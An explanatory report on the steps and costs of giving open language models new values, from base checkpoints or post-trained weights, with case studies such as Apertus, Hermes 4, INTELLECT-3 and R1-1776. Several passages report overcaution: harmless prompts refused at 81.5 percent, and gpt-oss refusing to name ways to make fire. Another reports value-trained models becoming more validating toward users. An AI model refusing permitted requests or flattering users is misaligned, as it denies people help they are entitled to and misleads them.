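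A base model may also refuse because it is predicting what an assistant would say. Pythia 12B, another open base model, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, although many of these refusals, like those from LLaMA 1, were statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Refusals are therefore weak evidence of hidden safety training. Because they also depend on how the prompt describes the speaker, a community that presents its model as a teacher in its own tradition might see different refusals from the same base.

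### Bases published without instruction data

Some developers have responded by publishing cleaner checkpoints. In August 2025, ByteDance released two versions of its 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS base, one with synthetic instruction data in pretraining and one without. ByteDance said it released the second version because such data "may affect the post-training research" (ByteDance Seed, *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release*, 2025). The comparison below, from ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), shows how much performance is lost by leaving the data out.

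| Test | With instruction data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 81.7 | 61.3 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.1 | 60.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 31.7 | 35.2 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 5.8 | 7.4 |

The instruction data raised the MATH score by 20 points but left general knowledge almost unchanged, and the version without it did slightly better on graduate-level science and short factual questions. The version without instruction data is still a competent base, with a MATH score close to the 63.5 and 61.1 that ByteDance measured for the Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-30B bases. ByteDance built its assistant from the version with instruction data, so comparing those two isolates what post-training changed.

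Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announces a lightly post-trained model, the full base model after 17 trillion tokens, and "TrueBase", an earlier checkpoint saved after 10 trillion. The company says that TrueBase contains no instruction data, while most base releases contain some. It saved TrueBase before annealing, the stage near the end of training when developers make each update smaller and often switch to their best data. Instruction data is typically added in the later phases that TrueBase skips, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*.

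TrueBase's training data does include machine-written text, however. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data supplier DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity's 20-trillion-token dataset. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rewriting web pages, in some cases as questions and answers. The report does not give the synthetic share of the first 10 trillion tokens, but TrueBase was probably trained on a lot of text in question-and-answer form. Such text teaches a model to follow a question with an answer, even if it contains no conversations with an assistant.

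Using such an early checkpoint also has practical drawbacks. Arcee AI warns that *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* needs substantial compute and expertise to fine-tune and may behave erratically. The model scores 78.5 percent on MMLU, but Arcee pretrained it on passages of only 8,192 tokens and added support for much longer documents after this checkpoint. A community that wanted its assistant to read a long legal commentary in one go would have to do the long-document training itself.

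Publishing a checkpoint from each training stage gives outsiders more choice about where to start. Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, including a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, before they added instruction data. They also released the midtraining data, so a group could delete the dialogues it objected to and run that stage again. For the 32-billion-parameter model, midtraining and the long-document stage together took about two and a half days on 1,024 processors, or roughly $120,000 at the $2 per processor-hour the team uses in its own estimates. Few communities could easily afford this, but it is a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

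The Swiss Apertus project does much the same for post-training. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists separate downloads of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 as a base, after SFT, after RL, after preference optimization and in its final form. The last stage trains this model to follow the Apertus charter, a published statement of the principles behind its behavior. A group with different principles could start from the checkpoint just before that stage, but the charter may already have influenced that checkpoint, because the paper describes the charter as guiding the alignment stages in general. The 70-billion-parameter version skips the separate charter stage.

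### Values learned from the pretraining text

A base model learns from what people wrote even if it has never seen an instruction. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified the political leaning and stances of texts in large samples of open models' training data. Every dataset leaned left, and the pretraining data contained more politically engaged text than the post-training data. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' behavior, a correlation that already appeared in most base models and persisted through post-training.

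This is good evidence that base models have political leanings, but weaker evidence that those leanings survive post-training without reinforcement from the data. The post-training data also leaned left, so it could have renewed a leaning that would otherwise have faded. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to post-train the same base model on data that leaned right.

Several studies that question the models directly find much less political leaning in base models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from a large survey of American voters. The base models' answers all placed them near the political center, while the tuned versions' answers placed them close to strong Democrats. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven pairs of base and chat models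 from labs in the United States, France and China, using multiple-choice questions in English, French and Chinese. It concludes that geopolitical bias enters in post-training and that the language of the prompt can amplify it.

Base models are hard to survey, though. The answers of a fourth base model in the American study, Mistral Nemo, depended entirely on the order of the options, so the researchers excluded it. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also finds that base models score near zero on political bias and that instruction tuning moves them left, but its estimates for the base models are very uncertain because their answers were poor.

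The two sets of findings can also be reconciled. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. After instruction tuning, the models were as consistent as strong partisans. An average near the political center can therefore hide many different views, each learned from some part of the training text. Post-training seems to narrow this range as well as shift it.

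This means a base probably has less of a settled position for the religious community to overcome. But the community's examples will not cover every question, and on the rest the model would probably give the answers its pretraining text made likely. Developers can also deliberately shape a base's behavior during pretraining, as *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) does by adding safety reflections to the text.

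### What "starting clean" can mean

In the loosest sense, a clean start means a checkpoint that has had no assistant post-training, even if it was trained on billions of tokens of dialogue in midtraining. A stricter standard also excludes checkpoints trained on instruction data that the developer added on purpose. TrueBase, the second Seed-OSS base and the Olmo 3 checkpoint from before midtraining appear to meet the stricter standard.

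Almost every recent model was trained on some text written by other language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares OpenAI's older davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the atmosphere. According to the paper, training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for later bases such as Llama and Mistral. Insisting on a base without such text would mean using a much weaker model. No base is free of values either, since even davinci-002 learned the opinions of the people who wrote its training text.

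A group that wants to give a model its own values probably needs only the middle standard, and may not need all of it. Worked solutions to algebra problems are unlikely to affect what a model says about divorce or lending at interest, but an assistant's replies to people who asked for personal advice are much more likely to. The group therefore needs to know whether the midtraining data contains another organization's answers on the subjects it cares about. It can search the data for Olmo 3. For TrueBase and Seed-OSS it has to rely on the developer's description, and for Qwen3.5-9B-Base it has neither the data nor a description.

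## Building new values from a base checkpoint: steps and cost

A group that starts from a base checkpoint must do its own post-training. Training a model on the values alone can take little compute. The Apertus project's charter stage, the last step in making its 8-billion-parameter model, took two hours on 128 GPUs. Most of the work goes into turning the base into a capable assistant, which a developer's post-trained weights already are.

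### Where values enter

The first step is to write a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. The religious community would list the texts and authorities it accepts and say which takes precedence when they conflict. It would also decide which questions the model should refer to a person, what it should refuse, and how it should speak to users outside the faith.

The community then needs demonstrations, the example responses for SFT. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of instruction tuning, describes three sources: people write the responses, a stronger model generates them, or a group's own model improves its answers over several rounds. The prompts determine which subjects the model learns to handle in the community's way, and the model learns the judgment of the person or model that writes the responses.

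Responses from another lab's model can carry over that lab's habits. Xu and colleagues found another assistant's name in a multilingual dataset they wanted for Apertus 1.5, so they regenerated the responses with other models. About 250,000 of their training conversations refer to the Apertus identity, mostly in the instructions at the top. The finished model still occasionally attributes itself to another provider, plausibly because of machine-written text in its pretraining data. Imported opinions, such as views on divorce, are much harder to find than a wrong name.

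During SFT, the mix of examples determines how much weight the values get. The text part of the Apertus mix had 3.7 million conversations, including about 16,000 safety examples written to teach refusals and 88 question-and-answer examples about a "Swiss Charter", probably the project's own charter. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 33.4 percent on the project's test of agreement with the charter.

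In preference optimization, values enter the model through the judge that rates its responses. For each prompt, the small Apertus model wrote 12 responses, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B rated them only for helpfulness. The highest- and lowest-rated responses formed the training pair. Agreement with the charter still rose by more than 22 points.

The same stage caused most of a large rise in refusals. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 3.6 percent after SFT to 81.5 percent in the finished model. Some of those prompts are reasonable to refuse, but the team had been tracking excessive refusals to limit them, so the size of the rise was probably unintended. A community that borrowed a judge in this way could end up with an assistant that avoids the subjects its members ask about.

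RL shapes a model's values through the scores its answers receive. A program can check the answer to an algebra problem, so RL on mathematics involves few value choices. To score answers about duties to an estranged parent, the community would need a judge with a written rubric, and the rubric would in effect become a second specification. Apertus's RL stage, which came before preference optimization, used only tasks with checkable answers.

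The charter stage uses a technique called self-distillation. The model answers a prompt $x$, and a judge that has read the charter writes feedback $f$ on the answer $y$. The same model then computes new token probabilities for that answer with the feedback added to the prompt. Training pulls the model's ordinary probabilities toward these:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

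Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the model when it is shown the feedback, and it is held fixed during this step. The model thus learns to write as if it had already received the feedback. The stage used 8,354 prompts, and adding more did not measurably help. The table shows the scores after each stage, in percent.

| Last stage completed | Charter agreement, 8B | Charter agreement, 70B | MATH, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
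| SFT | 33.4 | 41.7 | 35.2 |
| RL | 34.3 | 50.9 | 39.7 |
| Preference optimization | 56.8 | 72.2 | 44.6 |
| Charter stage | 66.7 | not used | 41.4 |

The last stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's charter agreement by almost 10 points and lowered its mathematics score by about 3. The team left this stage out of the 70-billion-parameter release because it had hurt that model's mathematics performance, a problem they later traced to mismatched software settings. With the settings corrected, the stage added only 2.4 percent to the larger model's charter agreement, so the gain at 8 billion parameters may not carry over to larger models.

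The model agreed with the charter more when it criticized its own answers than when Qwen3.6-27B criticized them (a win rate of 73.2 percent against 67.4), but it lost about 3 percent in mathematics. Xu and colleagues chose Qwen as the judge. A group that cared more about its values than about mathematics could reasonably have the model judge itself.

Evaluation also involves value choices, because a group keeps whichever version scores best on its tests. The community would want its own members to grade the model's answers to questions that were not in the training data. It would also have to test separately how well the values hold up under pressure or further training.

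### The cost of one SFT run

The computation in an SFT run is easy to estimate:

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

$N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 5 billion tokens, this gives

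$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{9}) = 9.6 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations.}$$

An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, performs roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in training, so the run takes 2.4 million GPU-seconds, or about 670 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour it costs about $1,300, and 64 GPUs would finish it in under 11 hours.

Measured speeds agree with this estimate. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that rate, 5 billion tokens would take about 710 GPU-hours. The formula's estimate is too low for very long texts, because the work of relating each token to the others grows with the length of the text.

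For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward training compute. The base behind INTELLECT-3, one of the cases below, has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active, so training it on the same 5 billion tokens would take about 250 GPU-hours. The GPUs still have to hold all 106 billion parameters in memory, which raises the number of machines a group needs.

### Data, RL attempts and staff

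Five billion tokens is 10 million responses at 500 tokens each, far more than a community could write. If its scholars wrote 10,000 responses at half an hour each, the work would take 5,000 hours and cost $200,000 at an assumed $40 an hour, about 150 times the cost of the SFT run. Those responses would supply only 0.1 percent of the tokens. The rest would have to come from public datasets or other models, and a group that wants its own values needs to check that material most carefully. It could give its own examples more weight by repeating them or training on them last.

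Generating training data also takes computation. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes, but teams discard many of the responses they generate. If a team keeps one response in ten and the generating model is as large as the one being trained, generation takes more than three times as many operations as SFT.

RL is more expensive because the model writes new training text throughout the run. It makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares their scores. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that discards such attempts and sorts problems by difficulty so that it produces fewer of them. The coding tasks also needed more than 4,000 isolated environments running at once to test the model's programs.

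RL adds two operations per parameter for writing each token, which brings the formula's total to eight. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take a 32-billion-parameter model about 1,800 GPU-hours at the training speed above. Real runs take far more GPU-hours because a model writes one token at a time, which uses GPUs much less efficiently than training does. Judges also need hardware. In the preference stage of the small Apertus model, a third of the machines were used only to rate responses.

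Few groups find good settings on the first attempt. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for SFT on Olmo 3, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This took about 36,900 GPU-hours and cost about $74,000. They spent another 12 hours evaluating, merging and checking the results. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 3,423 H100-hours for preference-optimization experiments on a single 14-billion-parameter model. Evaluation accounted for about 29 percent of the study's reported computation. The researchers were mapping the effects of different settings, so an ordinary project would need fewer runs.

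RL is harder to budget for because good results after SFT do not guarantee good results after RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) examines this problem in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers ran RL at least four times for each combination of data and method, and a single run could take five days on eight A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. Four runs of that length take 3,840 GPU-hours, and the whole study used more than a million.

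The work also requires staff. According to Interconnects, Junyang Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team told a workshop panel in 2025 that making a good general-purpose model takes roughly 100 people. A group that only does post-training needs fewer. The Hermes 4 report lists nine authors and the INTELLECT-3 report lists 22. Even five engineers working for half a year would cost $375,000, assuming $150,000 a year each. The community could reduce this cost by reusing published code and data, but it would still need people who can tell why a run has failed.

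### Teams that have done it

The Allen Institute for AI established the usual steps in 2024 with Tülu 3. It applied supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and RL on checkable answers to Meta's Llama 3.1 bases, and published the data and code. On the institute's tests, Tülu 3 did better than Meta's own Instruct versions. An outside team could therefore match a developer's post-training at the time, though long reasoning and tool use have since raised the standard.

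The table lists later cases. Its figures for Olmo 3 Think and INTELLECT-3 are upper limits that assume the whole cluster ran without a break.

| Model | Starting weights | Stages | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3 base | SFT, preference optimization, RL | up to 221,000 (H100) |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Olmo 3's best RL run | more RL | 113,000 (H100) |
| Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 4,454 (B200) |
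| Hermes 4 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | SFT | 12,864 (B200) |
| Hermes 4 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | SFT | 71,616 (B200) |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | SFT, RL | up to 737,000 (H200) |

Olmo 3 gives the clearest account of how long each stage of post-training takes. SFT took about two days. A full set of preference-optimization trials needed only 18 hours, but an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days. The final RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. At $2 per GPU-hour, the nine days of post-training cost up to about $440,000. The institute made both the base and the assistant, so there is no other group's version to compare. The base scored 43.8 percent on MATH, and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2. The test conditions differed, but the gap is large enough to show that a group has to add a lot of ability after pretraining.

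Hermes 4, from the American company Nous Research, comes closest to re-specifying a model's values. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "neutrally-aligned" family meant to refuse less and take on personas more readily. Nous trained the models on about 5 million examples, or 19 billion tokens, going through them roughly three times. For each task, the team generated many solutions, checked them with about a thousand automatic verifiers and kept the correct ones for SFT. There was no separate RL stage. If each run used all 192 GPUs, training took about one day for the smallest model and 15 for the largest. At an assumed $4 per B200-hour, the three runs would cost about $18,000, $51,000 and $286,000, excluding the cost of generating the data.

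The 14-billion-parameter model allows a direct comparison, because Alibaba post-trained the same base. The scores below are for both models in reasoning mode.

| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Alibaba's Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.1 | 97.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.8 | 68.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.8 | 91.6 |
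| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| RefusalBench (higher mostly means fewer refusals) | 74.3 | 42.2 |

Nous largely changed which requests the model refuses, with little loss of general knowledge. But the model fell well behind Alibaba's version in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Alibaba had an advantage because its small model could learn from larger Qwen3 models. Nous measured refusals with RefusalBench, its own set of 166 prompts, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to identify them. In three categories, including suicide and self-harm, a refusal raises the score. The comparison does not show that starting from the base was necessary, because Nous did not train a second version from Alibaba's assistant. The two larger models provide even weaker evidence, because the report identifies their starting point only as Llama 3.1, without specifying base or Instruct.

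INTELLECT-3 shows that an outside team can regain and surpass the lost ability if it spends enough on RL. The American company Prime Intellect started from Zhipu's published base checkpoint of GLM-4.5-Air and ran SFT and RL on 512 GPUs over two months, including trial runs. The resulting model scored 69.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, 8 percent above Zhipu's own post-trained version. On two years of AIME problems, it matched Zhipu's newer GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many parameters.

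Prime Intellect was not trying to change the model's values, however. Its RL tasks covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software engineering. The chat and instruction-following examples for SFT came from a public dataset distilled from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. A community that copied the recipe would get a strong reasoner, but R1 would probably strongly influence how it answered personal questions. Starting from a base avoids the original developer's post-training, but distilled data can still introduce the effects of another developer's.

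### What a few examples can teach

In 2023, two papers suggested that a base model needs very little post-training. *LIMA* fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model (65 billion parameters) on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference optimization or RL. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. The responses total perhaps a million tokens, so by the formula above, one pass takes about 16 minutes on one GPU.

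URIAL, a method from the paper *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the weights unchanged. It put a system prompt and as few as three fixed examples before each question, and the base model continued in the same style. The paper also compared base and post-trained models token by token and found that they mostly ranked the same next token highest. The differences were largely stylistic, such as linking phrases and safety disclaimers.

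Later results support part of this view by showing that small datasets work well for narrow changes. Han and colleagues cite work that adapted models to specific tasks with less than 0.5 percent of the original data. Xu and colleagues added 5,000 translation examples for each variety of Romansh, a Swiss language with few speakers. Bilingual raters scored the new 8-billion-parameter Apertus at 77.1 percent on translation from German into one variety and its predecessor at 51.8 percent, although the new model had also received more pretraining.

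A small set of examples can also prepare a model for RL. Senghaas and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model on 884 examples of web research, then ran 122 rounds of RL, during which its success rate rose. Like Apertus's charter stage, though, this experiment started from a model that could already follow instructions.

Broad ability takes more training. Han and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which instruction tuning did not reliably add knowledge or skill and could reduce them. Hermes 4 was trained on 3.5 million reasoning examples and still trailed Alibaba's model of the same size. In the Apertus experiments, adding worked reasoning to the training conversations raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points when the model reasoned before answering. It also lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the reasoning repeated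 endlessly. Teams go on to further training stages because of problems like this.

For the religious community, a thousand good examples might be enough to set the assistant's tone and its answers to common questions. But they would cover only a small part of the situations the specification applies to, and they would not teach a base model to work through a long legal text or use a search tool reliably.

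### The rising price of catching up

Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million GPU-hours DeepSeek used to make V3 in 2024, or 0.2 percent. A year later, the company said its RL budget for V3.2 was more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. For Olmo 3 Think, the share was about a sixth. Making Olmo 3.1 took another 21 days of RL on 224 GPUs, which raised the share to about 22 percent.

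Outside teams are using more compute too. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 648 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 2,086 for the 405-billion-parameter model. A year later, the Hermes 4 models of the same sizes took about 20 and 34 times as many GPU-hours, respectively, on newer GPUs. Both generations used SFT on Llama 3.1, so the increase came from how Nous trained the models, not from their size.

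RL tasks are also getting longer. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained its 2.4-trillion-parameter model on tasks ranging from single jobs to work lasting several days, with different sets of tools and increasingly complicated folders of files. Its reward system ran the model's code, judged text and images against rubrics, and used other agents to inspect the results. An outside group would have to build a similar system before it could start such a run. Alibaba had not published a technical report when the article appeared, so RL's share of the compute is unknown.

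A base checkpoint contains none of this later work. Interconnects wrote in 2025 that the leading bases had very similar scores and that post-training made most of the difference between finished models, sometimes raising a test score from around 40 percent to around 80. As developers put more into RL, a published base therefore makes up less of the finished model. How much this matters depends on what the group wants to build. An assistant that answers questions from a fixed set of religious texts may need little of the extra training. One that searches archives, compares rulings and drafts a school's curriculum over several hours would need a lot of it. A group with a small budget that wants to build the second kind has a strong practical reason to start from post-trained weights, even though they come with the developer's values.

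## Changing values in weights that are already post-trained

A group that starts from post-trained weights gets a working assistant and changes only part of its behavior. This makes training much cheaper, but the group has to find and replace any of the developer's refusals, tone and value judgments it does not want.

### What comes with the weights

According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), for example, OpenAI post-trained its gpt-oss models with SFT and a large RL stage, much as it had trained o4-mini, so that they reason and use tools before answering. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, comes close to o4-mini on reasoning tests, and runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

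The same training aligned the models with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and taught them to refuse unsafe prompts. The models probably refuse more than OpenAI intended. In NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), the smaller model refused to name five ways to make fire. It passed only 30 percent of a test of safe prompts that models tend to refuse.

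Developers can also pass on value judgments by accident. *Value Drifts* (2025) trained the same small Llama base on two general-purpose SFT datasets, both meant mainly to teach instruction following. The model trained on one dataset took a neutral stance on immigration much of the time, while the model trained on the other almost never did.

### The usual procedure and its cost

To change a post-trained model's values, a group first writes a specification of what should change and collects prompts on those subjects. People, or another model with the specification in its prompt, then write responses. The group trains the model on these responses with SFT, or pairs each one with the model's old answer and runs preference optimization. Many groups use LoRA for this step. The group then compares the model before and after training on the target subjects and on tests of knowledge, mathematics,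 programming and refusals.

Suppose the religious community prepares 50 million tokens, or 100,000 responses of 500 tokens each, for the same 32-billion-parameter model as before. By the compute formula above, one pass takes

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{7}) = 9.6 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations,}$$

which is 24,000 GPU-seconds, or about 7 GPU-hours. The table compares the two bills.

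| Item | From the base | From post-trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | 5 billion tokens | 50 million tokens |
| One SFT run | 670 GPU-hours, $1,300 | 7 GPU-hours, $13 |
| All post-training compute for a strong reasoner (Olmo 3 Think) | up to $440,000 | already done by the developer |
| 10,000 responses written by scholars | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Scholars' share of the SFT tokens | 0.1 percent | 10 percent |

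The SFT run costs a hundredth as much only because the dataset is a hundred times smaller. The community saves far more by not having to teach the model general abilities. Its largest remaining expense is the scholars' time. The scholars' responses now make up a much larger share of the training data, and the community could even train on them alone.

However, light training can have almost no effect on a post-trained model. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO and a small LoRA to strengthen 15 values, such as honesty and fairness, one at a time. They trained base and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, had them write on 212 political issues, and used another model to detect which values the texts expressed. In the post-trained models, training alone raised the average frequency of the intended value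 from about 3 percent to about 4 percent. A system prompt that asked for the value raised it to between 16 and 54 percent. The prompt had no clear effect on the base models, but training alone raised their average from under 2 percent to between 5 and 11 percent.

This experiment measures the wording of essays, not what a model decides in a hard case. The training was also fairly mild. With training and prompt combined, honesty appeared in an average of 25 percent of texts across all the models. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, which lets a model move further from its starting point, raised this to 59 percent. Even so, a group that tunes finished weights should compare the result with a plain system prompt before concluding that the training worked.

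Arora and colleagues also found side effects. Scores on knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but models trained and prompted for honesty or empathy refused more harmful requests, and those trained for creativity refused fewer. Models trained for any of the 15 values became more validating toward users. A group that tested only the value it wanted and a few standard benchmarks would miss these changes in refusal and validation.

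### R1-1776

In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a modified version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. R1 avoided questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with the government's official positions. Perplexity wanted to change those answers while keeping the model's reasoning ability.

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity collected its data by identifying about 300 censored topics, building a system to detect them in several languages, and gathering 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored responses. Finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to these prompts was one of the hardest parts, and Perplexity did not disclose exactly where its answers came from. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the dataset had about 40 million tokens, close to the size in the example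 above.

eWeek gives an example of the change. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 avoided a forecast and repeated China's claim to the island. R1-1776 gave a financial analysis and warned that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts, with people and language models as judges. Its model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, reports that mathematics and reasoning scores stayed level with the original's.

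Outside researchers confirmed the change in the 70-billion-parameter version, but only at its original 16-bit precision. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. An 8-bit copy, which takes half the memory, refused 10 groups of topics that are politically sensitive in China, while the 16-bit original refused none of them. Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version during development but served the 8-bit one to customers. It had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

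R1-1776 shows that an outside company can change a finished model's political answers without rebuilding its reasoning. But Perplexity's task was relatively easy because it could list the topics in advance, and many of the questions had factual answers that it could check.

### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to change a model's whole manner. They gave the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B 11 different characters each. One character was sarcastic, one was loving, and another put humanity's flourishing above everything else.

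For each character, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in view, while the model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the model to favor the larger model's answers. Next, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers used these 12,000 transcripts for SFT. Both stages used LoRA with a rank of 64.

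To measure the change, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and a judge inferred the choice from the reply. About 25,000 such choices gave a ranking of roughly 150 traits for each model. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for the loving character, so assistants from three different developers now chose much the same traits.

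Retrained models could still slip back into the style of a standard helpful assistant. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the retrained model continued it. Models that had been through only the DPO stage slipped back more often than those that had also been through the SFT stage. A classifier trained to recognize the characters scored between 0.66 and 0.84 out of 1 on replies from the DPO-only models, and between 0.86 and 0.95 on replies from models after the SFT stage.

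The training did little damage to general knowledge. With the flourishing character, Llama's score on MMLU fell from 67.4 percent to 64.1, which is within the margin of error, and Qwen's stayed at about 74. Qwen lost almost 7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers did not test programming or tool use, which are among the main reasons to start from a finished model. All three models were small. GLM-4.5-Air was both the teacher and the judge of traits, so the trait rankings may partly reflect GLM-4.5-Air's own version of each character.

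The main limitation for the community is that the new characters changed the style of the models' answers more than the substance. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one sentence. The caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions also refused, each in its own style. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that character fine-tuning can change a model's behavior while barely changing what it internally treats as true. The change was somewhat deeper with Open Character Training, especially in the larger model tested.

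Similar methods can change decisions if the constitution specifies them. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, gave two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters a precise attitude to risk, in which $x$ dollars are worth

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

An agent with this attitude values a coin flip for $100 at about $38. It should therefore take a sure $40 over the flip, but still prefer a 75 percent chance of $600 to a sure $5. The teacher was a frozen copy of each model with the constitution in its prompt. A LoRA version without the constitution answered 960 open-ended prompts and learned to match the teacher.

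The Gemma models needed more than 2 million tokens of training to behave almost like their teachers. The Qwen models improved much less on average, although the best Qwen versions did very well when the researchers changed the form of the questions. General knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 points of the originals. All four models also became more inclined toward immediate rewards, which was not part of the constitution. A community could therefore follow a published recipe closely and get a different result because it started from another developer's weights.

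### Chat formats and low-precision weights

OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss on one prompt layout, called harmony, and published software that produces it. The community would have to convert its examples to this layout, because a model can perform much worse with a format other than the one it learned. The community would also have to decide how to handle the reasoning that comes before each answer. Scholars normally write only the answer, so someone would have to write or generate reasoning that leads to it.

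Old behavior can show up in the reasoning as well as the answer. Rager and colleagues found that when the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 refused a question, its reasoning section was almost always empty. The 8-bit copy of R1-1776 did the same when they asked about Tiananmen Square. With the section forced to be empty, DeepSeek-R1 refused only 3 of 100 harmless requests, so the empty section is probably more a symptom of the refusal than its cause.

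Low-precision weights are also hard to fine-tune directly. OpenAI published most of gpt-oss's weights in MXFP4, a format that stores each weight in four bits, so it can take at most 16 values before scaling. Fine-tuning changes weights in much smaller steps than the format can represent. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* therefore recommends converting the model to 16 bits per weight before training. At 16 bits, the larger gpt-oss model takes about 234 gigabytes and no longer fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

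Converting the tuned model back to four bits can undo some of the training. If the allowed values are 0.5 apart and training moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, rounding returns it to 1.0. The table shows NVIDIA's measurements of this loss, in percent, for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model.

| Version | Safe prompts passed | Reasoning in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 4-bit | 30 | 16 |
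| After SFT, 16-bit | 98 | 99 |
| After SFT, rounded to 4-bit | 59 | 89 |
| After SFT and rounding-aware training, 4-bit | 97 | 100 |

Simple rounding removed more than half of the improvement on safe prompts. The last row adds a second round of training, in which the model makes its predictions with rounded weights while the software stores the updates at higher precision. This moves the weights to values that preserve the new behavior after rounding. Rounding may also have caused Perplexity's 8-bit model to lose its new answers. A group therefore has to test the exact version that its users will run.

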